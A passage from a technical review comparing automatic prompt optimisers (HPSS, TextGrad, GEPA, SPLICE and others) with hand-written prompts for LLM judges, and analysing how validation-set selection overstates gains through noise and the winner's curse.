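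The other two criteria used categories. For one of them, the judge had to decide whether a topic was too broad, too detailed, about right or not applicable. Rewriting the prompt raised F1 on customer chats from 0.408 to 0.648 with DSPy and from 0.455 to 0.673 with AdalFlow. On a smaller set of customer complaints, DSPy's gain was only 0.011.

Human-labelled examples helped more consistently. Jang and Silavong's own method draws ten sets of eight examples, each with roughly the same mix of scores as the training data, and keeps the set on which the judge makes the most mistakes, whereas DSPy's bootstrapping looks for cases the judge already gets right. Adding these examples to the seed instructions raised DSPy's average correlation by about 0.10. A person could do this by hand, so the result supports writing better prompts by hand as much as it supports using optimisers.

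The smallest data set had only 100 cases. At that size, a correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.09, so changes of a few hundredths on one criterion could be due to chance. Jang and Silavong found several statistically significant gains from their example selection, but they report no significance test comparing rewritten instructions with the seed prompt.

They also tried JudgeBench, a public test in which the judge picks the better of two answers. With between 6 and 30 training cases per subject, rewriting the instructions had no effect in any of the four subjects. Average accuracy stayed at 46.5%, slightly worse than chance. Human-labelled examples raised it to 50.9%.

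Jang and Silavong also compared their optimised prompts with DeepEval, a software package based on G-Eval, and report an average improvement of 110% outside the customer-chat data. However, DeepEval scores on its own fixed scale, and even the unoptimised instructions usually beat it, so much of the improvement comes from using the raters' scale.

### Published templates

Wen and colleagues made the broadest comparison with published templates. They tested HPSS on news summaries, chat replies, short stories, and two sets of hotel and restaurant descriptions. The test half of each data set had 180 to 800 items. G-Eval and CloserLook normally average 20 answers from the judge for each text, while HPSS used a single answer.

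| Average Spearman correlation, five data sets | Answers per text | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench template | 1 | 0.428 | 0.387 |
| G-Eval | 20 | 0.458 | 0.447 |
| CloserLook | 20 | 0.487 | 0.459 |
| CloserLook with human-scored examples | 1 | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| CloserLook with human-scored examples | 20 | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| HPSS | 1 | 0.537 | 0.508 |

HPSS beat the MT-Bench template by 0.109 with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.121 with Qwen. It beat the best hand-written set-up, CloserLook with examples and 20 answers, by 0.038 with both models, using about a twentieth as many judge calls. HPSS also beat every template in nine of the ten combinations of model and data set. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on the stories, where HPSS scored 0.545 and CloserLook scored 0.555. When Wen and colleagues averaged 20 answers for HPSS too, its score rose to 0.578.

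Other optimisers did less well in the same experiment. OPRO, two simpler searches through the same options, and APE, which has a model reword the prompt, averaged between 0.452 and 0.495 with GPT-4o-mini. All of them scored below the best hand-written set-up, which reached 0.499 but needed 20 answers per text. APE also scored below CloserLook with examples, which reached 0.470 with a single answer. APE's average on the stories, 0.462, was no better than the MT-Bench template's 0.464.

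Wen and colleagues ran the search once with GPT-4o-mini and three times with Qwen. Across the Qwen runs, HPSS's results for each criterion had a standard deviation of at most 0.03. This measures variation between searches, but not variation from which items were in the test half. For the 180 chat replies, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a lead of 0.03 on one data set could be chance. Consistency across data sets is better evidence than a lead on any one of them.

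The comparison also favoured HPSS because it tuned a separate prompt for each criterion of each data set using human scores, while the templates were designed for general use. A person writing prompts by hand could have used the same 800 scored summaries to try a different scale or to test moving the rules to the end of the prompt. But with Qwen as the judge, HPSS still beat the templates on summaries and chat replies even with only about 100 scored items from each.

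The optimised prompts also often contained human-written text. With both judge models, human-written criteria did better on average than either criteria the judge wrote for itself or no criteria. These differences were small compared with the variation between tasks, and the best prompt for judging the coherence of chat replies had no criteria. HPSS mostly improved how the prompt arranged and used material that people had already written.

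Gains were smaller for pairwise comparison. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen on three sets of answer pairs, comparing optimised prompts with the MT-Bench pairwise prompt and the best hand-written prompt from *LLMBar*, a benchmark on following instructions.

| Accuracy (%) | MT-Bench prompt | *LLMBar* prompt | HPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTO-J pairs | 79.2 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| LLMBar pairs | 61.9 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
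| MT-Bench pairs | 76.5 | 77.8 | 78.9 |

HPSS's 1.1-point lead on the MT-Bench pairs is smaller than the 1.5-point standard deviation between search runs. On the AUTO-J pairs, two other optimisers tied with HPSS, and the best prompt differed from the starting prompt in only one feature, so a person who tried each option once would have found it. Wen and colleagues conclude that people had already refined pairwise prompts fairly well.

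*Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* describes how Snowflake, a data company, applied TextGrad to judge prompts that developers were already using. The prompts were for three judges from TruLens, an open-source evaluation tool. These judges check systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. One decides whether the documents are relevant to the question, another whether they support the answer (groundedness), and the third whether the answer is relevant. Snowflake ran the judges on GPT-4o.

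Neither TextGrad nor DSPy improved the judges with its standard settings. Snowflake's team then looked at the groundedness judge's mistakes and found that it was too lenient. It recognised 88% of the supported statements, which is good recall, but its precision was only 62%, so 38% of the statements it accepted lacked support. The team chose one of the benchmark's 11 data sets, where precision was particularly low, and ran TextGrad on it for 15 rounds with a heavier penalty for false acceptances. TextGrad added two lines to the prompt. One told the judge to consider indirect evidence, and the other began "Be cautious of false positives".

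On about 11,000 examples not used for optimisation, precision rose to 78%, recall fell to 85%, and F1 rose from 0.723 to 0.808. False acceptances fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while false rejections rose from 561 to 624. Chance cannot explain a change this large across so many examples. The team does seem to have used the same examples to diagnose the low precision, because the scores it relied on are identical to the "before" scores here. That probably matters little, since a single decision to be stricter can't fit the quirks of 11,000 cases.

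The scores for the two relevance judges are weaker evidence because neither judge's gain was measured on held-out data. Snowflake calculated the scores on the entire data set, including the examples TextGrad had used. It also used the "test" part as a validation set, accepting each new prompt only if it did better there.

Snowflake also published scores for the judges in MLflow, another open-source tool with its own prompts. These scores provide a second baseline, using prompts that TextGrad did not start from.

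| F1 | TruLens seed prompt | TruLens after TextGrad | MLflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.723 | 0.808 | 0.755 |
| Relevance of documents | 0.620 | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Relevance of answer | 0.754 | 0.789 | 0.799 |

TextGrad's optimised prompts scored 0.085, 0.024 and 0.035 higher than the seed prompts. Compared with MLflow's judges, they scored 0.054 higher, 0.005 higher and 0.010 lower. Much of the apparent benefit came from starting with prompts that were worse than MLflow's.

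It's also unclear how much of the groundedness result is due to TextGrad. People found the fault, chose the data and decided what to penalise. Anyone who knew that the judge was too lenient could have added a warning about false positives, but Snowflake did not test a hand-written version of that warning. TextGrad's additions also didn't always have the expected effect. For document relevance, it added a warning about false negatives, but recall fell from 90% to 87% and precision rose.

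### Detailed hand-written prompts

Acharya and colleagues started from a much fuller prompt in their test of SPLICE on HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers with human ratings. Their hand-written rubric described each level of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They tried six judge models, from the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured the average Spearman correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

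The study compared two ways of improving the rubric. In Best-of-N, a model writes N new versions without seeing any of the judge's errors, and the program returns whichever scores best. In iterative search, the model criticises the judge's results and revises the prompt over several rounds.

| Prompt | Average Spearman correlation, six judge models |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rubric | 0.555 |
| One rewrite | 0.476 |
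| Best of 5 rewrites | 0.546 |
| Best of 10 rewrites | 0.484 |
| Best of 15 rewrites | 0.518 |
| Greedy search (keeps one prompt) | 0.610 |
| Beam search | 0.673 |
| Beam search that can keep earlier prompts | 0.674 |

Across the five values of N tested, Best-of-N's correlation averaged 0.049 below that of the hand-written rubric, partly because the experiment required it to discard the original prompt even if every rewrite was worse. A developer would keep the old prompt in that case. With only one rewrite, asking a model to improve a careful rubric without showing it any mistakes lowered the correlation by 0.079 on average. For one judge model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the correlation fell to 0.18.

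The Best-of-N scores also show how noisy the experiment was. Choosing from ten rewrites should work at least as well on average as choosing from five, yet the score dropped from 0.546 with five to 0.484 with ten. Differences of several hundredths between these averages can therefore arise by chance.

Iterative search beat the rubric by up to 0.119. This is the best result for an optimiser against a detailed hand-written judge prompt, but Acharya and colleagues measured it on the same 400 validation examples that the search used to choose its prompts. In their separate experiment on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a gain of 5.9 percentage points on the validation set fell to 0.1 on the test set. The HelpSteer2 gain is large enough that some of it would probably remain on new examples, but there is no test score to confirm this.

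*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) used a separate test set. Its judge decides whether an academic reference is genuine or "hallucinated", meaning that its details are invented or wrong. Most of the hallucinated references are real ones that the researchers altered, so their labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. The hand-written prompt listed the types of error to look for.

The researchers ran GEPA on this prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. GEPA chose its prompt using 200 validation references, and the researchers tested it on 831 others. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on bad references and on genuine ones.

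| | Hand-written prompt | After GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, validation | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, test | 70.2% | 76.1% |
| Bad references caught, test | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Genuine references wrongly flagged, test | 46.8% | 22.4% |

The held-out gain was 5.9 points, compared with 10 on validation. The standard error of the difference is about two points, so the improvement is probably real. The optimised judge correctly cleared about 76 more of the 312 genuine references in the test set but missed about 65 more of the 519 bad ones, so it made only about 11 more correct decisions out of 831.

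Whether the optimised prompt makes a better judge depends on how people use it. A conference checking thousands of mostly genuine references would benefit greatly from halving its false alarms, but someone who wants to catch every invented reference in a single paper might prefer the original prompt.

Changing the wording by hand could have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues tried three other versions of the prompt on 150 references with four judge models, though not with Haiku. For GPT-5.1, a shorter version cut the share of genuine references it flagged from 58% to 21%, and the share of bad ones from 91% to 72%. Balanced accuracy rose by about nine points, more than GEPA achieved with Haiku. The same short version lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's balanced accuracy by about five points. These figures are rough because the sample included only 69 genuine references, and GPT-5.1 gave no verdict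 in 6% of cases, which both rates exclude. Still, a few hand-written alternatives would have been a harder baseline for GEPA than the single default prompt.

### A better prompt or a better model

Developers who want a more accurate judge can also pay for a stronger model. The HPSS and *HALLMARK* experiments had opposite results on whether this helps more than optimising the prompt.

Wen and colleagues compared the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with its 72-billion-parameter version on four of their data sets. With the MT-Bench template, the smaller model's average correlation was 0.423 and the larger one's was 0.490. HPSS raised the smaller model's average to 0.536. Optimising the prompt added 0.113, while moving to a model five times the size added 0.067. (One of the smaller model's scores, 0.366, is taken from their main results because the table for this comparison lists GPT-4o-mini's 0.431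 instead.) With CloserLook, examples and 20 answers, the larger model averaged 0.491, almost the same as with the MT-Bench template.

In *HALLMARK*, the choice of model affected accuracy more than prompt optimisation did. With the same hand-written prompt, balanced accuracy on the test set was 70.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 84.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 86.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Optimising Haiku's prompt with GEPA added 5.9 points, which closed about 40% of the gap with Opus. The optimised Haiku wrongly flagged about as many genuine references as Opus did, but caught 75% of the bad ones, compared with 90% for Opus. Kim and colleagues didn't optimise the prompt for the stronger models, which might have improved as well.

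The difference probably arises because the judges lacked different things. To rate a summary, the judge must apply the raters' standard, which a prompt can convey through criteria, examples and a suitable scale. To spot a swapped author or a slightly altered title, the judge must know the original paper. A prompt can make the judge more or less suspicious, but it can't supply thousands of missing titles and author lists.

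The HelpSteer2 results fall between the two. With the best kind of search, the correlation was 0.614 for Qwen3-VL and 0.736 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 0.122 gap between these optimised judges is about as large as the average gain from optimising the rubric, although all these figures come from validation data.

The choice can also depend on cost. Finding an optimised prompt takes many judge calls, but the prompt then works with a cheap model. The initial expense is worthwhile for a developer with a large, steady stream of texts to judge, but not for somebody with a few hundred.

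### The six comparisons side by side

The results use different measures, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable between rows.

| Study and optimiser | Judge models | Data and split | Hand-written baseline | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhen and colleagues, rewriting with chosen labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro and three others | SummEval and coaching replies; 60% training, 40% test | Request for a score on the wrong scale | Lower squared error on test cases | Average of five runs; stopping point chosen without a described validation set |
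| Jang and Silavong, DSPy and AdalFlow | GPT-4o | Four in-house sets of 100–1,250 cases; five-fold cross-validation | Instructions without examples | Rewriting alone: +0.003 (DSPy) and +0.049 (AdalFlow) in correlation | No significance test for rewriting alone; small data sets |
| Wen and colleagues, HPSS | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B | Five data sets; 50% validation, 50% test | MT-Bench, G-Eval and CloserLook | +0.109 to +0.121 over MT-Bench; +0.038 over the best set-up | One run with GPT-4o-mini, three with Qwen |
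| Snowflake, TextGrad | GPT-4o | Groundedness: about 11,000 separate examples | TruLens prompts; MLflow judges | Groundedness F1: +0.085 over the seed, +0.054 over MLflow | Very small sampling error for groundedness; relevance scores include optimisation data |
| Acharya and colleagues, SPLICE | Six, from Nemotron Nano to Claude Opus 4.6 | HelpSteer2; 400 validation examples, no test score | Rubric describing each level of five criteria | Best-of-N: −0.049; iterative search: up to +0.119 | Measured on the examples used for selection |
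| Kim and colleagues, GEPA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 validation and 831 test references | Prompt listing types of error | +5.9 points of balanced accuracy | Standard error of about two points |

None of the six studies tested a prompt that experts had revised against labelled cases. The HelpSteer2 rubric and the citation prompt are the most detailed baselines, but neither paper describes experts rewording the prompt after reading the judge's mistakes. These experiments therefore don't show whether an optimiser would beat an expert who had the same labelled cases and a few days to work on the prompt.

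## How are prompts selected on a validation set, and why does the score overstate the gain?

In the *HALLMARK* and film-review experiments, gains on the validation set shrank or almost disappeared on new cases. This often happens because an optimiser picks the prompt with the highest validation score, and a high score is partly luck. The size of the drop depends mainly on how many cases the validation set contains and how many prompts the optimiser tries.

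### Rules for keeping a prompt

The simplest validation gate is keep-if-better, also called greedy acceptance. The optimiser scores the new prompt on the validation set and keeps it only if it beats the current one, as TextGrad did in its 2024 experiments. Other gates also accept ties, or require the improvement to reach a minimum margin or pass a statistical test. The score can be any measure of agreement, such as the mean absolute error (MAE) that Kleinkop and colleagues used on SummEval.

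Many optimisers also use best-of-many selection, in which they score several prompts and keep the best. HPSS and GEPA do this at the end of a run. Others do it every round, picking the best of several rewrites and then comparing it with the current prompt.

In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), GEPA's minibatch check used three cases, while the full validation set had 150. A rejected rewrite took 6 calls and an accepted one 156, but a single changed answer among the three could decide whether a rewrite was scored on the full set.

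The rule for selecting a prompt can matter as much as the candidate prompts. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, simulated different selection rules on one fixed set of prompts for MultiNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Without a penalty for long prompts, 75% of the simulated validation samples led to a prompt that beat the seed prompt significantly on the test set, compared with none when the penalty was applied.

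### The noise in one comparison

Suppose an optimiser runs an old prompt and a new one on the same n cases. For each case, let d be 1 if only the new prompt is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average of d.

Let q be the share of cases on which exactly one prompt is right, and let Δ be the true gain. Since d² is 1 on those cases and 0 on all others, its average is q, and the variance of d is q − Δ². The variance of the measured gain is therefore

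(q − Δ²) / n ≈ q / n.

The approximation works because Δ² is usually tiny (0.0025 for a gain of 5 points). Cases that both prompts get right or both get wrong add no noise.

In the shop example, the new prompt correctly rejected five more bad replies and wrongly rejected three more good ones. If no other verdicts changed, q is 0.08 and the standard error is √(0.0796/100), or 2.8 points, which is larger than the measured gain of 2 points. A rewrite with no real advantage that changed eight verdicts would do at least this well 36% of the time, the same as the chance of getting five or more heads in eight coin tosses. If the shop had tested each prompt on a different sample of 100 replies, the standard error would have been about 5 points.

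The same reasoning applies to scores on a scale, where d is the change in the judge's error on each case. Cohen's kappa and Spearman correlation are not simple averages, so experimenters usually estimate their noise by resampling the cases.

Noise can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim each got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 new cases, one beat the other by 8.3 percentage points. If two prompts differ on 20% of cases, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 24 cases is about 9 points, so a tie is weak evidence that they are equally accurate.

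### Picking the best of several rewrites

Luck is as likely to lower a single rewrite's score as to raise it, but when several rewrites are compared, the one with the highest score tends to have been lucky. Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out how large it should be for prompts.

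Their model divides the error in a rewrite's measured gain into two parts. One part is shared by all the rewrites in a round, because the optimiser compares them all with the same current prompt. If that prompt happened to do badly on these cases, every rewrite looks better by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which rewrite wins, and it averages zero on fresh cases. The other part is specific to each rewrite. Its variance per case, v, is half the variance of the difference between two rewrites' scores. If exactly one of two rewrites is right on 15% of cases, v is about 0.075.

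Now suppose that K rewrites are all exactly as good as the current prompt. On average, the best of them will appear to gain

κ_K × √(v / n),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16. With four rewrites, 50 cases and v = 0.075, the apparent gain is 1.03 × √(0.075/50) = 0.04, or 4 points, although the true gain is zero.

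| Average apparent gain of the best rewrite (points) | 50 validation cases | 200 validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rewrites | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 rewrites | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Four times as many cases halves the error, while four times as many rewrites raises it by about 70%.

If some rewrites are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. The real fraction of the lead is s² / (s² + v/n), where s is the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects. With 50 cases and s = 4 points, the winner of four rewrites scores about 5.7 points above the average rewrite, and roughly half of that lead is real.

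The gate adds a further bias, since a bad rewrite gets through only when noise makes it look better than the current prompt. If a rewrite is truly 4 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points, it passes a keep-if-better gate 16% of the time. When it passes, it appears about 2 points better on average.

Experimenters can estimate the effect of chance from their own results. Marchenko and Somov resampled their test cases 4,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, so that all the true gains were zero, and recorded the highest gain that remained. In one task, prompts had to identify toxic comments about eight groups of people and were scored by balanced accuracy on whichever group had the lowest. The best of 36 prompts beat the seed prompt by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points expected by chance. On MultiNLI, the best of 33 prompts gained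 3.8 points, well above the 1.4 expected by chance. These were test scores, so even a test set overstates the gain if people use it to choose the best prompt.

### The pre-registered experiment

Hu and Tang tested the effect on models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one.

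The tasks were classification and arithmetic, not judging. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it matches a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents. The arithmetic task was GSM8K. Each seed prompt was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run, and finished the analysis script ten minutes after that run started. Each run had 20 rounds, all using the same 16, 64 or 256 validation cases. The mistakes came from a separate pool of 256 cases, so the size of the validation set affected only the choice of prompts. They measured held-out accuracy on another 600 cases. Each result below is the average of eight runs.

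| Model and task | Held-out gain in points, with 16 / 64 / 256 validation cases | Final validation score minus held-out accuracy, with 16 / 64 / 256 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

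The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four rows, but not for Banking77 (p = 0.058). On that task, the average reported gain with 16 cases was 12.5 points, although held-out accuracy fell slightly.

A final score can be wrong because of selection, and also because the seed prompt's score on a small set may be too high or too low. Subtracting the seed's error from the final score's error gives the overstatement of the gain. In the second half of the runs, this overstatement averaged 13.6 points with 16 cases, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

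Hu and Tang also wrote one TREC prompt themselves, a 141-word glossary of the 50 labels. It raised the 7B model's accuracy from 37.2% to 54.5%. That gain of 17.3 points is more than the automatic runs achieved with 16 validation cases and less than they achieved with 256. The glossary added less than a point for the 1.5B model, whose best automatic prompts described broader categories, gave worked examples and restricted the output format. Hu and Tang used the glossary only as a comparison for the automatic gains, and they don't describe revising it after reading the models' mistakes.

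### Why larger validation sets did not always find better prompts

A larger validation set led to better prompts on TREC, where held-out gains rose by 10.5 points for the small model and 6.4 for the larger one. It made no clear difference on GSM8K or Banking77, probably because those runs produced few good prompts for more accurate scoring to identify. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out cases. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite was worse than the current prompt.

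Larger validation sets also leave less of the budget for searching. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as the task model and a 27-billion-parameter model writing the prompts. After 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 prompts when it used 16 validation cases, but only nine when it used 256. It therefore compared many prompts inaccurately with the smaller set and a few accurately with the larger one, and the gains on held-out data were about the same.

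This trade-off works differently in MIPROv2 because it writes its instructions before the search begins. In this experiment, it chose from 16 instructions whatever the size of the validation set. On TREC, the larger set doubled the held-out gain and did better in all five runs, but each full validation pass took 16 times as much compute.

| Optimiser and starting prompt | Task | Validation cases | Gain on validation set | Held-out gain | Overstatement |
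|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one-sentence seed | TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| | | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| | | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, already optimised prompt | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| | | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 20.9 |
| | | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence seed | TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
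| | | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 |
| | Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 |
| | | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

The rows that start from an already optimised prompt are the most relevant to a developer who has a careful judge prompt. With 16 validation cases, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on both tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA had written these starting prompts in an earlier run, so the result doesn't show how much it would improve an expert's prompt, but a validation set this small would be just as noisy in that case.

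The winner's curse formula predicted the pattern of overstatement better than its size. For GEPA on TREC with 16 cases and a one-sentence seed, it predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, but the actual figure was 26.5. One reason is that GEPA builds each new prompt on earlier winners from the same validation set, whereas the formula describes a single choice among fresh rewrites.

### Reusing one validation set

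Optimisers normally use the same validation cases for a whole run, which causes no special problem in the first round. For rewrites accepted in that round with 16 cases, Hu and Tang's model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. However, the prediction was sometimes wrong by several points in individual settings.

Later rewrites each added 5.2 points of error, less than the 9.7 the model would predict on fresh cases. This is probably because a lucky validation score makes the current prompt harder to beat. Suppose a prompt has a true accuracy of 80% but scores 88% on the validation set. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 84% will usually score below 88%, so the optimiser rejects it. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". Their results fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

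Lock-in blocks some good rewrites, but it may also block many bad ones. In a small TREC experiment with 64 validation cases and three runs, drawing fresh cases every round raised the number of accepted rewrites from 16 to 33, but the average held-out gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the program reused the same cases. This is weak evidence against fresh cases, because the runs that used them also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Fresh cases also require many labels, 1,280 for 20 rounds of 64 cases.

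### Stricter acceptance rules

If keep-if-better accepts too many lucky prompts, one remedy is to require stronger evidence. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) treats each decision to accept a prompt as a series of bets. The program runs the old and new prompts on one case after another and ignores cases where both are right or both are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new prompt is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is right. It accepts the new prompt if the stake reaches 20.

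If the new prompt is no better, these bets don't increase the stake on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The program can therefore stop as soon as it has enough evidence. But the rule is demanding, because a new prompt needs eight wins without a loss, or ten wins with one loss.

Shawn tested PACE mainly on GSM8K with small Qwen2.5 models and 40 validation cases. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, and removing it produced a large improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them gave no improvement on new cases. PACE accepted only the useful change. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points.

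In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Keep-if-better still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of which didn't help, while PACE accepted almost none. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under keep-if-better, but Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs did not reproduce this loss.

PACE's guarantee covers one fixed rewrite tested on fresh cases. Even then, a program that tests 100 useless rewrites could accept up to five on average. The guarantee no longer holds if the program picks the best of several rewrites using the same cases, or reuses those cases across rounds, as most optimisers do.

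Hu and Tang's pre-registered study compared keep-if-better with three stricter rules:

- **McNemar's test** accepts a rewrite only if its wins significantly outnumber its losses.
- **The Bayesian gate** adjusts the measured gain using the results of an earlier pilot run, which showed how often rewrites help.
- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best rewrite on half the validation cases and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

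For single decisions on 16 fresh cases, the Bayesian gate beat keep-if-better by 0.77 points on average, mainly because it accepted fewer rewrites. Over whole runs with 16 reused cases, none of the three rules beat keep-if-better. The Bayesian gate finished 2.1 points below it and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, with standard errors of about one point. On the two TREC settings, McNemar's test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points below keep-if-better.

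The main drawback of a strict rule is that it also rejects good rewrites. On TREC with the smaller model, McNemar's test accepted only two rewrites in eight runs, so most runs missed even the large gain available from replacing a one-sentence prompt. If lock-in was already blocking many rewrites, a stricter test would also have had fewer bad ones to reject.

PACE did well in Shawn's experiment because the useful change added 57 points and was easy to detect. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it added about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18. Changes to an already careful judge prompt are likely to add less than that, and a strict test on a small validation set would miss most of them.

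### Results with judges and other tasks

Fox, Markham and colleagues found a similar overstatement when they optimised LLM judges (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). Their judges read the transcript of a medical consultation and a written note, and looked for facts missing from the note. The main measure was how often a judge scored a note with a missing fact below the complete version, where 50% is chance.

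GEPA optimised two prompts, one that checks the note for each fact in turn and one that scores the whole note. It drew its feedback from 45 consultations and chose prompts using 20 others. The test set was another 47 consultations that GEPA never used.

| Gain over the seed prompt (points) | 20 consultations used for selection | 47 new consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that checks each fact | +5.2 | −2.3 |
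| Prompt that scores the whole note | +7.3 | +0.4 |

The first prompt grew from 564 to 3,183 characters, and its new rules were medically sensible, such as treating a suspected diagnosis differently from a confirmed one. But its gain was not statistically significant even on the 20 consultations used for selection, where it did better on eight pairs of notes and worse on three. The held-out data rule out a gain of more than about 2.7 points.

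The second result is less certain. When Fox and colleagues ran that judge's seed prompt three times on the same test notes, its score ranged from 53.1% to 64.9%. This variation between runs adds noise beyond the q/n in the earlier formula, so a gain or loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

GEPA did produce one useful prompt in the same study, which had the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check each one. With this prompt, the judge flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions, compared with 24.6% for a hand-designed procedure with separate steps. The hand-designed procedure raised fewer false alarms, though, at 2.7% compared with 6.2%.

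The overstatement is sometimes smaller. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports that 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation set and 5.2 on the test set. The optimiser also used the validation cases as feedback, so some of the difference may come from rules that overfitted those cases. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, nine also improved on the test set, and the other three each lost one test case. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* also reports a smaller gain on 500 new tasks than on the 24 used for selection.

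*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) tested prompts for extracting information from hospital discharge summaries. An automatic process revised the prompts using 150 notes, and agreement was nearly the same on 150 new ones. However, this was agreement between different versions of the prompt, not with human labels. It was also a median over many pieces of information per note, which reduces the effect of luck.

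### Audit sets and repeated splits

An audit set is a small test set on which the developer scores only the seed prompt and the final prompt. Hu and Tang tried several sizes. Scoring both prompts on 64 audit cases takes 128 model calls, a tenth of the 1,280 that a 20-round run with 16 validation cases uses to compare rewrites.

Without an audit, the gains reported for those runs were too high by 10.8 points on average across all the acceptance rules, and the root-mean-square error was 15.5 points. The 64-case audit removed the average bias and reduced the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points, which is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. An audit of this size can show that a reported gain of 30 points is false, but it can't reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from no gain.

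The earlier formula gives a similar figure. If the seed and final prompts differ on 20% of cases, the standard error with 64 cases is √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 500 cases.

If a team dislikes the audit result and runs the optimiser again, it needs new audit cases, because the old ones have now influenced the choice of prompt.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a method that starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts from a finished search. It splits a new set of cases in half, uses one half to give each prompt a weight, and scores the prompts on the other half. It repeats this with ten different splits, averages the weighted scores, and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

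Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on university-level mathematics and law questions with 11 open models. The best prompt's own score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, while SIREN's figure was within 0.2 points of it. That comparison is biased towards SIREN, because the reference is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule. With the settings they used, a prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only about a tenth more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and a developer who uses only the best prompt should expect a result above it.

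Another of their comparisons gives a better idea of how much of the winning score was luck. They picked the best prompt on one half of the cases, scored it on the other half, and averaged the scores over ten splits. The average was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on the full set, so the winner's curse was small here, at least for the final choice from the shortlist.

### What generalisation bounds promise

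A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how high a prompt's error on new cases is likely to be. Unlike an audit, it uses the same cases as the search. It allows for selection by covering every possible prompt at once, with a larger margin for prompts that seemed less probable beforehand. One standard form is

true error ≤ measured error + √((−ln P(p) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m),

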